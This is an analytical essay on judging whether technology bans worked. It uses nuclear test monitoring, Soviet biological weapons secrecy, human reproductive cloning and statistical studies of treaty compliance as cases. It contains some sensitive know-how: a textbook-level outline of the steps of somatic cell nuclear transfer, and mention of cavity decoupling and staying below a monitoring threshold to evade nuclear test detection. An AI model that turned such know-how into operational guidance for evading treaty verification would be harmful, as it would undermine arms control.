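For much smaller explosions, a lack of detections is weak evidence that no test took place. In February 2026 an American official accused China of a secret test at Lop Nor on 22 June 2020. The network had found nothing consistent with a test that day. In a second statement, the CTBTO (2026) said it had registered two very small events 12 seconds apart, far below its threshold, and could not determine their cause from those data alone. China denied the accusation. Liang's (2026) *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that the Norwegian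 seismology foundation NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no sign of a test in satellite images and judged the open evidence inconclusive.

American officials put the event's magnitude at about 2.75. Under the National Research Council's formula for that region, that magnitude corresponds to an explosion of about 20 tonnes of TNT if solid rock surrounds the explosive. A tester can weaken the signal by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, which in hard rock might reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. The same signal could therefore come from an explosion of 400 to 800 tonnes in such a cavity, and it could also come from a small earthquake.

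Kitov also searched the network's data for 21 to 23 June 2020 again, using a method that looks for signals resembling those of past events nearby. The search produced 30 candidate events, compared with one event in the official bulletin. Their timing suggests that most came from mining and other industry, and analysts would still have to confirm them. But they show how many events can go unlisted in data the network has already collected.

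The treaty bans explosions of every size, but *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy*, a 2026 paper on verifying very low-yield tests, points to the lack of robust means to detect the smallest ones. The target events "no nuclear explosions" and "no explosions above a kiloton" therefore have very different values of d. A violator who knows the threshold can stay under it. The National Academies (2012) estimated that, even with a perfect cavity, an evader in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America would have to stay below a kiloton to keep the risk of detection at 10% or less. That limits what the evader can learn from a test, so monitoring may itself prevent some violations.

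### What makes a breach easier to detect

Physical traces help most when they travel far and few innocent activities produce them. An underground explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away and can leak distinctive radioactive gases. A weapons laboratory, by contrast, grows microbes in equipment that a vaccine plant might also use. *Under the Microscope*, a Stanford study of declassified intelligence documents, attributes the American underestimate of the Soviet programme mainly to this ambiguity. The treaty added to the ambiguity by allowing defensive research, so even proof that anthrax had escaped from a military site did not show what the anthrax was for.

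Some traces last long enough to correct the record. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records from Sverdlovsk, but autopsy specimens survived. Sahl, Pearson and colleagues recovered the anthrax genome from them 37 years later (*A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, 2016).

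A secret shared by thousands of people can last for years if each of them is very unlikely to reveal it. If each of n people independently has a probability p of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which rises quickly with n unless p is tiny. If all 65,000 people had worked in the Soviet programme throughout the 14½ years before Pasechnik left, his would be the first defection from Biopreparat in almost a million person-years. That overstates the staff at any one time, but the true defection rate would still be very low. Secrecy within the programme also limited what any one person could reveal. According to a National Defense University paper, even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn about high-level decisions. The number of people who know enough, can reach an outsider and would be believed is probably a better guide to the risk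 of a leak than the total number of staff.

Whether a violation is detected also depends on the violator's motive. North Korea wanted the world to know about its tests, and He Jiankui announced his gene-edited babies himself. When the main reward for breaking a ban is fame, violators often reveal themselves. The Soviet Union had the opposite incentive, because exposure would have hurt it diplomatically and a secret weapon kept its military value. The value of d for one kind of violator may therefore be useless for another, even under the same ban.

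### False reports

Claims that an event did happen also need checking. After North Korea announced a nuclear test in 2009, the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's 2009 Nuclear Test* could not rule out a conventional explosion designed to look nuclear. There was even less evidence for Clonaid's claims that cloned children had been born.

Accusations can also be false. During the 1980s the United States accused Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, but investigators eventually found the charge unsubstantiated. The Soviet Union spent decades falsely accusing the United States of using biological weapons. Leitenberg describes how, after the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, the FBI and the army used a double agent to tell Moscow, falsely, that a secret American programme was continuing. He concludes from interviews with Soviet officials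 and scientists that the deception did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the treaty.

If false reports arrive at a rate of f a year whether or not the ban works, they make silence less likely by the same factor in both cases, so the likelihood ratio for silence does not change. They do make each report less trustworthy, since the share of reports that are true is rd/(rd + f). With 0.2 real events a year (r), a one-in-ten chance of detecting each (d), and one false report every 20 years (f = 0.05), only about 29% of reports would be true.

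## Difficulty and demand: reproductive cloning

How much credit cloning bans deserve depends mostly on r, the yearly rate of cloned births we would expect without them. A cloned birth requires someone who can clone a person and someone who wants a cloned child enough to accept the cost and the failures. If either was missing for most of the time since Dolly, r was low, and the absence of a cloned child is weak evidence that the bans worked.

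### How cloning works and why it usually fails

Biologists call the method somatic cell nuclear transfer. A somatic cell is any body cell other than an egg or sperm. Gouveia, Huyser and colleagues (2020), in *Lessons Learned from Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer*, describe the steps:

1. A doctor collects mature, unfertilised eggs from a donor.
2. An embryologist removes the egg's chromosomes. An ordinary microscope does not show them in a human egg, and the early trick of staining them and shining ultraviolet light on them damaged the egg. Polarised light avoids the damage. In monkeys, that one change raised the share of embryos reaching the blastocyst stage, about a week after fertilisation, from 1% to 16%.
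3. The embryologist fuses the emptied egg with a body cell, using an electric pulse or an inactivated virus.
4. Chemicals or another pulse start the egg dividing, as a sperm normally would.
5. The embryo grows in a dish. To make a child, a doctor transfers it to a womb. To make stem cells, researchers take it apart instead.

Most cloned embryos die because the egg only partly resets the body cell's DNA. A skin cell's DNA carries chemical marks that keep skin genes on and many other genes off, and an embryo needs a very different set. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application*, compared cloned monkey embryos with embryos made by injecting a sperm into an egg. The cloned ones had lost some of the marks that normally distinguish the mother's copy of a gene from the father's, and their placentas were overgrown and calcified.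 They also implanted less than half as often. Among the fetuses that died, half of the cloned ones had died by about day 60 of pregnancy, compared with about day 130 for the others.

### Other species as a comparison group

Few laws restricted the cloning of laboratory animals and pets, so other species show how fast cloning advances when it is largely unrestricted. Dolly, born in July 1996, was the only lamb from 277 nuclear transfers, according to Scientific American's *A Clone in Sheep's Clothing*. Only 29 of the 277 became embryos, according to Vision's *Dolly*.

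Dogs are an especially useful comparison because somebody wanted a cloned dog straight away. In August 1997 a team at Texas A&M University began trying to clone a dog called Missy, with $3.7 million of private money. *Birth of clones of the world's first cloned dog* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2017) recounts that the project failed, partly because dogs ovulate immature eggs. A Korean team produced the first cloned dog, Snuppy, in 2005. It transferred more than a thousand embryos to 123 dogs, which led to three pregnancies and two puppies, Snuppy and one that died after a few weeks. The British geneticist Robin Lovell-Badge told RFE/RL that these numbers showed why nobody should try to clone humans.

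Researchers did not clone monkeys by somatic cell nuclear transfer until 2018. Axios' *Remember Dolly?* (2018) reports that a Chinese team got two healthy long-tailed macaques from 79 embryos, but used cells from a fetus. Almost anyone who wants a human clone wants a copy of someone already born. HealthDay's *Cloning by Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer Feasible in Monkeys* reports that when the same team used cells from adult monkeys, it got 22 pregnancies in 42 surrogates but only two live babies, which soon died. *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer* describes success a year later with cells from a living, gene-edited monkey.

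Rhesus monkeys were even harder to clone. Liao and colleagues transferred 484 embryos by the standard method and got one baby, which died within a day. They then moved the inner cells of cloned embryos into the outer shells of normal ones, so that the fetus would have a healthy placenta. That produced one male, who was still healthy after two years.

| Animal | Embryos transferred | Surrogates | Pregnancies | Live births | Births per embryo |
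|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep, 1996 | 29 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 3.4% |
| Dog, 2005 | about 1,100 | 123 | 3 | 2 (one died in weeks) | 0.2% |
| Dog, Snuppy cloned again, reported 2017 | 94 | 7 | 3 | 4 (one died in days) | 4.3% |
| Long-tailed macaque, fetal cells, 2018 | 79 | 21 | 6 | 2 | 2.5% |
| Long-tailed macaque, adult cells, 2018 | 181 | 42 | 22 | 2 (both soon died) | 1.1% |
| Long-tailed macaque, cells from a living edited monkey, 2019 | 325 | 65 | 16 | 5 | 1.5% |
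| Rhesus macaque, standard method, 2024 | 484 | 96 | 22 | 1 (died within a day) | 0.2% |
| Rhesus macaque, normal placenta, 2024 | 11 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 9% |

If governments had banned dog cloning in 1997, the ban would have looked like a complete success for eight years. A ban on cloning monkeys from body cells would have looked just as successful for almost 21 years. Monkeys are closer to humans than dogs are, so difficulty alone could explain the absence of a cloned child up to about 2018.

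Practice has not made cloning efficient. Olsson, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *Insights from one thousand cloned dogs*, report that their centre had cloned more than 1,500 dogs, but just over 2% of transferred embryos became live puppies. *Factors Influencing the Production Efficiency of Cloned Pigs*, a large analysis from January 2026, found rates between 1.5% and 2.9%. Many clones are also unhealthy at birth. In *Factors influencing the efficiency of generating genetically engineered pigs by nuclear transfer*, 243 of 318 cloned piglets were born alive and only 97 were clinically healthy. Cloned dogs do better, according to the cloning centre's own figures. Olsson and colleagues found no early deaths or extra disease among puppies that were healthy at birth, apart from a few accidents of care.

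### When a human attempt became plausible

The first famous success with cloned human embryos was a fraud. The South Korean scientist Hwang Woo Suk claimed in 2004 and 2005 to have derived stem cells from them, but investigators found that he had fabricated the results. He later cloned dogs and is one of Olsson's co-authors. In 2007 an American team made stem cells from cloned monkey embryos. None of its members planned to clone children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Monkey embryos cloned for stem cells, scientists say*. A New York group made human stem cells in 2011, but they had three copies of each chromosome instead of two, as CIRM's *Caffeine held the key to creating embryonic stem cells from cloned embryos* explains.

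The breakthrough came in 2013, when a team in Oregon used caffeine to keep eggs from activating too early and derived four human stem cell lines, according to Alzforum's *Scientists Create Human Stem Cells by Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer*. The team's paper, *Human embryonic stem cells derived by somatic cell nuclear transfer* (2013), reports that with the best eggs, as few as two were needed to make a line. The donor cells came from fetal skin, but in April 2014 another team used skin cells from adults, including a person with type 1 diabetes. GEN (2014) noted that such results were renewing fears of reproductive cloning.

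These results showed that a cloned human embryo could survive for about a week in a dish, but not that it could survive nine months in a womb, and the monkey results suggest that most would not. The best date to start counting years without reproductive cloning is therefore probably early 2019, when researchers had both a working method for human embryos and live monkeys cloned from an animal already born. That gives almost eight years up to December 2026, or thirteen and a half if the 2013 embryos were good enough to attempt a pregnancy.

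Restraint may have caused some of the difficulty. Since 1995, the United States has barred federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos. Human eggs are also scarce, and Gouveia and colleagues put a realistic success rate at one blastocyst per ten eggs. California allows researchers to reimburse donors' expenses but not to pay for their time, whereas Oregon allows full payment, and the Oregon team did pay. Still, monkey researchers faced none of these rules and took until 2018, so the rules probably did not delay a cloned child by much before then. They may matter more now, because restraints on human work are one likely reason that nobody has published a test of the new placenta method on human embryos.

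### Would anyone want to?

In May 2026, 86% of Americans told the polling organisation Gallup that cloning humans was morally wrong and 9% found it acceptable. Acceptance was 7% in 2001 and peaked at 16% in 2018. In January 2003, 86% wanted cloning that results in a human birth to be illegal.

However, polls are a poor guide to whether anyone would buy a clone. In another Gallup poll, 82% opposed cloning pets, but companies sell cloned pets. The Texas company ViaGen charges $50,000 for a dog and $35,000 for a cat, according to the website GReverse. Companies also clone horses. In 2010 a clone of the champion polo mare Cuartetera sold at auction in Buenos Aires for a reported $800,000. In September 2026 a team in Chile produced a cloned polo pony, and its leaders have founded their own embryo company. The market needs only a few thousand willing customers, and the 9% of American adults who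 find human cloning acceptable amount to more than 20 million people. Finding cloning acceptable is very different from wanting a clone, but if even one in a million of those people wanted one, there would be about 20 customers.

The pet market shows that a business can survive a 2% success rate when its customers are rich enough and animals bear the failures. With human cloning, women would bear them. At the rates of the two most successful long-tailed macaque experiments, a clinic would need between 10 and 13 women for every live birth, and most of their pregnancies would end in miscarriage. The newer placenta method took seven rhesus surrogates, but that figure comes from a single birth. A customer could hire surrogates, but the women would have to accept those odds, and the baby might be ill.

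Infertile couples, the customers would-be cloners mentioned most often, also have better options. Sperm injection helps men who produce very few sperm, and couples can use donated eggs or sperm, or adopt. Cloning offers something more only to people who cannot produce eggs or sperm but insist on a genetic link to their child. Even they may eventually have an alternative, since researchers have grown working eggs and sperm from mouse stem cells. Parents who want to replace a dead child have no alternative to cloning. One such father, a West Virginia lawyer, reportedly put about $500,000 into Clonaid's laboratory there before the Food and Drug Administration intervened.

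Scientific interest seems to have fallen as well. Olsson and colleagues count nearly 6,000 publications on mammal cloning in 1997 and fewer than 500 in 2017. The size of the drop is doubtful, because the 1997 figure is so large that their search probably also caught papers on cloning genes. But if interest in cloning animals fell too, bans on human cloning are unlikely to be the main reason for the decline.

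### The people who said they would try

In January 2001 Severino Antinori, an Italian fertility doctor, and Panayiotis Zavos, a reproductive physiologist in Kentucky, announced that they would clone children for infertile couples. They later fell out. In 2002 Antinori said that a woman was pregnant with a clone and due to give birth in January 2003, but he never produced a child or any evidence.

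In December 2002, Clonaid announced the birth of a girl called Eve, who it said was a clone. Comparing her DNA with that of the woman she was supposedly cloned from could have shown within days whether this was true. Clonaid promised such a test, then withdrew the offer.

Zavos gave the most detailed account. In January 2004 he said that he had transferred a cloned embryo to a woman, and soon afterwards that she was not pregnant. In 2009 he told *The Independent* that he had made 14 cloned human embryos and transferred 11 of them to four women, none of whom had a lasting pregnancy. Even if this is true, it is weak evidence that human cloning is impossible. At the monkey rate of 2.5% births per embryo, 11 embryos would fail to produce a baby 76% of the time, and his chances were surely worse, since nobody had yet made a good cloned human embryo. In *The Father of Human Cloning Speaks Out*,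 an interview with Zavos recorded in 2020, Vaughn (2026) remarks that the subject had largely dropped out of public discussion for about 16 years.

A few people were willing to break the taboo, and laws did not stop them from trying, or at least from claiming to, but they lacked the skill, and the people who had it were unwilling. National Geographic's *Monkey Clones Created in the Lab. Now What?* (2018) quotes one of the scientists behind the 2018 monkeys as saying "There's no intention to apply this method to humans". This separation between the willing and the skilled may be the best argument that restraint worked. If disapproval kept every competent embryologist away from customers like the lawyer in West Virginia, it could have prevented a birth even though those customers still wanted one. Before 2018, though, even competent scientists could not clone a monkey from body cells.

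### The rate without restraint

Estimating r requires imagining that all laws, regulators' interventions and professional rules against human cloning vanished in 2019, while the biology and ordinary public attitudes stayed the same. The rate is then the number of serious cloning programmes that would start each year, multiplied by the chance that each one would lead to a live birth.

Three groups came forward in the six years after Dolly, or about one every two years. Publicity was at its height then, so 0.5 programmes a year is a reasonable upper figure. No comparable group seems to have announced itself since Zavos's claims in 2009, which suggests a much lower figure, perhaps one every 20 years. But restraint was in place during those years, so the lack of announcements can't show how many groups would have tried without it.

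A programme that transferred 50 embryos would have about a 10% chance of at least one birth at the standard rhesus rate of 0.2% per embryo, and a 72% chance at the best long-tailed macaque rate of 2.5%. A new human clinic would probably do worse than an expert monkey laboratory, so 10% to 50% is a fair range. Multiplying the number of programmes a year by the chance of success gives 0.005 births a year with the low estimates and 0.25 with the high ones. A middle guess of one programme every seven or eight years, with a 30% chance of success, gives about 0.04 births a year.

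The table applies the likelihood calculation to the eight years since 2019, on the assumption that effective restraint gives a 98% chance of no birth in that time.

| Births per year without restraint | Chance of none in 8 years anyway | Likelihood ratio | Fall in the chance of a birth due to effective restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 96% | 1.02 | 2 percentage points |
| 0.04 | 73% | 1.35 | 25 points |
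| 0.25 | 14% | 7 | 84 points |

At the middle rate, the world would probably have no cloned child in 2026 even if nobody had ever restrained cloning, so the absence of one should barely change anyone's opinion of the bans. At the high rate, the absence is fairly good evidence that restraint worked, though the likelihood ratio falls from 7 to under 3 if half of all cloned births would stay secret.

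The start date matters about as much as the rate. At 0.04 births a year, the chance of no birth even without the bans is 73% counting from 2019, 58% from 2013 and only 30% from 1997. Applying the high rate to all the years since Dolly would give a likelihood ratio of more than 1,600 in favour of the bans, but nearly all of that would come from years when nobody could have cloned a child.

Scientists who clone animals sometimes imply a higher rate. Castro (2026) reports in *The researchers who achieved Chile's first cloned horse* that the team behind the Chilean polo pony thinks cloning humans "would not be complicated" and that the only obstacle is ethical. Making the embryo may be simple for them, but their first clone, a cow born in 2008, died at three months, and success with a horse is a poor guide to success with primates.

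### Countries without a ban

About 46 countries, fewer than a quarter of the total, have formally banned human cloning, according to an undated count from the Center for Genetics and Society. Some of these laws are older than Dolly. *Variations and voids* reports that an Austrian law of 1992 implicitly prohibited cloning. In the United States, members of Congress introduced a bill within days of the news about Dolly and many more later, but Congress passed none of them, according to The New Atlantis' *Part Four: Cloning Policy in the United States*.

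The UN declaration of 2005 did not fill the gaps. It asks states to prohibit human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life, and each state can decide what that covers. The divided vote is also a poor measure of demand for cloned children, because Britain, France and Japan voted against the declaration although all three had banned reproductive cloning. They wanted to protect research on cloned embryos, and Britain said at once that its own would continue, as Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non binding human cloning ban* reports. UNESCO discussed a binding convention from 2008 to 2011. Its working group recommended one, abandoned the idea and recommended it again before UNESCO dropped the subject. Langlois describes a revival of the discussion in 2015, with more agreement that a ban was needed but no practical progress.

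The absence of cloned births in countries without a ban is evidence against the claim that bans worked, but its strength again depends on the rate. Suppose that half of the world's capable clinics are in places without a ban, and that only bans are holding back the other half. If the worldwide rate without bans would be 0.25 births a year, we would expect one cloned birth in the unbanned places in eight years, with a 37% chance of none. If customers from elsewhere travelled there, we would expect two births, with a 14% chance of none. At this rate, the absence is evidence against the view that many people were eager to clone and only the law stopped them. At the middle rate, the chances of no births are 85% and 73%, so the absence is very weak evidence.

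Defenders of the bans can reply that professional norms and the safety record deter people in those countries too. The International Society for Stem Cell Research wants a ban on transferring cloned embryos to a womb, and the American Society for Reproductive Medicine considers reproductive cloning unethical. Some countries without a statute have other rules. China, where the monkeys were cloned, forbids reproductive cloning by ministerial regulation.

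The reply is correct, but it is weaker evidence that the laws worked than it first appears. Cloning's safety record would frighten most doctors and patients even without any rules, so it counts as difficulty and lowers r. Professional norms are a kind of restraint, but if they are strong enough to prevent cloning where it is legal, they would probably prevent most of it where it is illegal, leaving less for the law to prevent. The law would matter mainly for people who ignore their colleagues, and one such group, Clonaid, responded to American regulators by moving abroad.

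Norms also have limits. McDonald Kennedy (2026), writing for the Center for Genetics and Society, summarises an investigation by the news site STAT into three-person IVF, which combines the DNA of two parents with an egg from a donor. The United States prohibits it, but clinics in countries without regulation now routinely sell it to foreign patients. It requires some of the same skills as cloning, because an embryologist has to move chromosomes from one egg to another. The comparison isn't exact, since three-person IVF is less taboo than cloning and much more likely to produce a healthy baby. But it shows that some clinics will sell what other countries forbid when patients want it and it works well enough. That these clinics don't offer cloning suggests that demand is weak and results are poor.

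Bans may still affect people outside the countries that passed them. Gouveia and colleagues, one of whom has made cloned human embryos, write that the United States prohibits reproductive cloning and that the United Nations has banned human cloning in all forms. Both statements are wrong. If experts believe this, other embryologists in countries without a ban may also think that cloning is illegal there, in which case the absence of reported cloning in those countries is partly an effect of bans elsewhere. This possibility makes those countries an imperfect comparison group and is a reason not to put the effect of the laws at zero. Even so, at the middle rate, the probability that all forms of restraint together prevented a cloned birth is only about one in four, and national laws account for only part of that.

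## Selection: bans on what nobody wanted, and lists that hold only successes

Most governments that banned human cloning gave up nothing they wanted. Governments, companies and scientists accept restraint more readily when they have little to lose, so a large share of existing bans cover things that were unlikely to happen anyway. If analysts look for successful restraint by searching for technologies that nobody built, they also miss the attempts at restraint that failed. Both problems make restraint look more effective than it is. Political scientists have studied the first problem mostly in treaties, which are numerous enough for statistics.

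### How a useless treaty can look effective

Suppose 100 states consider a treaty against some weapon. Only 25 are tempted to build it, and without a treaty each of those would have a 40% chance of doing so within 20 years. Eighty states join, including 10 of the tempted ones, while the other 15 tempted states are among the 20 that stay out.

| | Members that build it | Outsiders that build it | Gap |
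|---|---|---|---|
| The treaty does nothing | 4 of 80 (5%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 25 points |
| The treaty halves the chance for tempted members | 2 of 80 (2.5%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 27.5 points |

observed gap = effect of the treaty on its members + gap that would have existed anyway

Here 25 points of the difference would have existed without the treaty, which adds 2.5 at most. Simply comparing members with outsiders will show a big difference whether or not the treaty works.

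Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, raised this problem against scholars they called the managerial school, who had found that states mostly keep their treaties with hardly any threat of punishment and inferred that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues accepted the finding but disputed the inference. They imagine a school board member who attends 30 concerts and finds that her district's orchestras make as few mistakes as a rival district's, despite holding 75% fewer rehearsals. Before she concludes that rehearsals are useless, she should check whether her orchestras have switched to easier music.

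The difficulty of the music corresponds to a treaty's "depth", meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. If every member does exactly what a treaty requires, its depth and its effectiveness are the same, so full compliance with a shallow treaty shows very little.

To explain why states might prefer shallow treaties, Downs and colleagues model two states that each have a 100% tariff and agree to cut it. Either could gain in the short run by cheating, but the other could retaliate by raising its own tariff, and that prospect deters them both. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In their example, two periods of retaliation are enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even endless retaliation can't deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%. States that can't or won't punish each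 other will therefore sign modest treaties and keep them.

Some of the history fits the argument that states comply with treaties that require little of them. The first SALT agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the Americans had none under construction, and it let the Soviets finish those they were building. SALT II allowed the two arsenals to grow by 50% to 70%. Most of the cuts in emissions of chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that damage the ozone layer, came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol against them. The Washington naval treaty of the 1920s required much more, and its members broke it repeatedly. The United States built two aircraft carriers of about 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, and Japan cheated systematically. The START treaty fits less well, since it cut nuclear warheads by about 40% without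 provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system that had built up the arsenal no longer existed, so the cuts might have come anyway.

Measuring depth also requires estimating what states would have done without the agreement. Downs and colleagues suggest basing this estimate on the situation when states signed, or on the trend before that, and admit that both are crude. The situation at signing is a particularly bad guide for research bans, because a ban on something nobody has done yet changes nothing on the day it starts. Such a ban looks completely shallow even if the field was about to grow quickly. Critics who call the ban on blinding lasers shallow therefore need evidence about what armies were planning, as well as the fact that no army had deployed such lasers.

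### A dispute over one article of one treaty

Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that sign Article VIII of its treaty promise not to restrict payments abroad for ordinary transactions such as imports. This promise has nothing to do with research, but it suits the study of selection because both signers and non-signers have often imposed restrictions, which can be counted.

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, used yearly data on up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. Signers had restrictions in 26% of the years observed and non-signers in 76%. The political scientist Beth Simmons had already adjusted for measurable economic differences, in a study published in 2000, and found that signing made a state up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. But the timing looked suspicious. Among states that eventually signed, the share with restrictions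 fell from 70% to 31% in the years just before they did so. The IMF encourages this sequence, because it usually urges members to sign only after they have removed most of their restrictions.

Researchers can't directly measure some of the things that lead a government to sign, such as a sincere belief in open markets. Von Stein therefore estimated three equations together, for whether a state signs, whether a signer imposes restrictions and whether a non-signer does. Each equation has an error term for everything unmeasured. If the error in the signing equation is correlated with the error in a restrictions equation, some hidden factor probably affects both decisions, and the model can remove its influence. For signers the correlation was −0.53, which means the hidden factors that made states sign also made them less likely to impose restrictions. After this correction, signing reduced the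 probability of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a state had lifted them, and by almost nothing after that. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII mainly screens its members, because joining takes enough effort that states with no intention of complying stay out.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time. They argued that governments that don't mean to comply stay out partly because breaking a promise later would damage their reputation, and that the same risk restrains the governments that join. They also pointed out that states may lift restrictions before signing because they want to sign, in which case part of what looks like selection is an effect of the treaty.

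Simmons and Hopkins also had statistical objections. One variable in von Stein's model predicted signing almost perfectly, which makes estimates from such models unreliable. Von Stein had also changed several things at once, including how the model accounted for the time since a country's last restriction. When Simmons and Hopkins reran it, the effect in the first year was 10 points with the correction for hidden factors and 14 points without it. Selection therefore explained only a small part of the drop from Simmons's original 27 points.

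They matched each signer with a similar country that did not sign. For 66 signers, they looked at the four years before signing, the year of signing and the year after. They then searched 1,634 six-year periods for one in which a country had the same average record of restrictions over the first four years and a similar estimated probability of signing, but didn't sign. They included two signs of political will, which were whether a country had opened its economy to foreign capital and whether it belonged to the world trade system. They found matches for 42 to 47 of the 66 signers, depending on how they filled in missing data. In the year after signing, signers were 24 percentage points less likely than their matches to impose restrictions, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 43 points.

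Von Stein's 13 points lie well inside that interval. Both studies find some effect soon after signing, but its size and duration remain uncertain. Matching can adjust only for measured differences, as Simmons and Hopkins acknowledge, while von Stein's model adjusts for unmeasured ones by making strong assumptions about their distribution. The matched estimate also leaves out roughly a third of the signers, because they had no similar non-signer to compare with.

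### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is closer to a research ban. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. They also accept inspections and get access to civilian nuclear technology. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, 6 of 13 statistical studies found less proliferation among members, and the other 7 found mixed results or no significant relationship.

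States join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for different reasons. Some never wanted a bomb and were happy to promise not to build one. Others did want one, joined under pressure from allies, and then found that inspections and the threat of sanctions made a weapons programme too risky. Some governments may also regret a predecessor's signature but fear that expelling the inspectors would reveal their plans. All of them appear in the data as members without a bomb, and those that want one have strong reason to hide it.

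Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) tried to deal with this by estimating how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year. The estimate is meant to capture, among other things, how much the country wanted to keep its nuclear options open. They then compared pairs of "country-years" (one country in one year) that had very similar estimates, but where one country had joined and the other had not. For states at high risk of seeking nuclear weapons, they estimated the chance of starting to do so at 6.65% a year outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it. If those rates held for 20 years, about 75% of such states outside the treaty would try at some point, compared with about 20% of those inside.

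This is probably the best statistical evidence that a weapons ban made a difference. According to CSIS, the study's checks suggest that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse the result. But a secret decision to build a bomb could be such a factor, because it would affect both whether a country joins and what it does next. There have also been so few nuclear weapons programmes, with such uncertain start and end dates, that reclassifying a handful can change a study's findings.

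Treaties that only screen may still be useful. Kaplow (2015) argues that several screening institutions together reveal what states want, and that this information can affect how other states behave. For example, a government that refuses to join any agreement against nuclear weapons signals something about its intentions to its neighbours, even if the agreements restrain nobody.

### What 224 evaluations found

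Steven Hoffman, who studies global health and law, led a ten-year project to combine the statistical evidence on all kinds of treaties. His article for Democracy Without Borders describes how the team went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations. The team's paper, published in 2022, has the blunt title *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. Only about 82 of the 224 evaluations gave enough detail for the researchers to combine their results statistically, according to a co-author's interview in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*

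Only trade and finance treaties consistently had positive results. Treaties in other areas, including the environment and human rights, mostly had no measurable benefit, and a few may have done harm. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* cites the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the study linked to a rise in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that enforcement mechanisms could make environmental treaties more effective. That fits the argument of Downs and colleagues, who noted that enforcement grew stronger as trade agreements became more demanding. Under the old trade rules, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, but the World Trade Organization made rulings automatic unless every member objected.

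Selection makes these averages hard to interpret. Finance is the area where treaties seem to work, but von Stein found that states there had often changed their behaviour before signing. The apparent harms may come from selection in the opposite direction. Von Stein compares a treaty to a drug that sick people take and healthy people avoid, so that those who take it are in worse health whatever the drug does. Countries with a growing child labour problem may likewise be keener to join a treaty about children. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, a protocol for a review of this kind, includes a plan to compare results by study design because weak methods may distort the size of the effect. This comparison can expose some of the bias, but even the strongest designs available are the ones Simmons, Hopkins and von Stein were arguing about.

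These studies do not show that research bans fail either. A government that must reduce child labour under a treaty has to change the behaviour of millions of people, which takes money and officials, while a cloning ban requires a few hundred clinics not to start something new.

### What better statistics would not fix

All of these methods need an outcome that varies. Researchers could estimate the effect of Article VIII because signers broke the rule in a quarter of the years observed and non-signers imposed restrictions in three quarters. No country has had a known cloned birth, with or without a ban. Even a careful match between Britain and a similar country that lacks a ban will therefore give an estimated difference of zero, whether the bans prevented nothing or deterred clinics everywhere.

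Comparing a treaty's members with outsiders also misses any effect the treaty has on both. If the Non-Proliferation Treaty made nuclear weapons less respectable everywhere, or reassured outsiders that their neighbours would not build them, then outsiders had fewer weapons programmes because of the treaty, and the comparison understates its effect. Measuring that effect would require a comparable world without the treaty. The comparison also gets worse as more countries join. Almost every country now belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the few outsiders, such as India, Pakistan and Israel, have very unusual security problems.

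Governments also join treaties when their intentions change. Suppose a new leader abandons a weapons programme and signs a treaty in the same month. Even perfect yearly data on every country would not show whether the leader would have restarted the programme without the treaty, though minutes and letters from inside the government might.

### Collecting technologies that nobody built

Research bans are few and varied, so some researchers collect individual stories instead. Maas has gathered about 160 candidate cases of paths not taken. His essay for Verfassungsblog includes strategically promising technologies that were delayed, abandoned or never built, although many people at the time thought them inevitable. The causes vary widely. Weavers worked for five thousand years without the flying shuttle, introduced in 1733, apparently because nobody had noticed the opportunity. Japan's Tokugawa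 rulers banned firearms for 250 years. The physicist Edward Teller's planned bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built.

A list of technologies that nobody built can show that restraint sometimes happens, but not how often. Suppose 1,000 technologies once looked promising. Three hundred turn out to be impractical or unprofitable, and their developers drop them. Restraint stops 5% of the 700 that would have worked, or 35. The list would then have 335 entries, and about one in ten would be a case of restraint. If restraint had never stopped anything, the list would still have 300 entries, so readers can learn almost nothing from its length about how often restraint works.

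Maas points out that people forget abandoned projects, which suggests that the list is missing some cases of restraint. But people also forget unworkable ideas, and these probably outnumber the forgotten cases of restraint.

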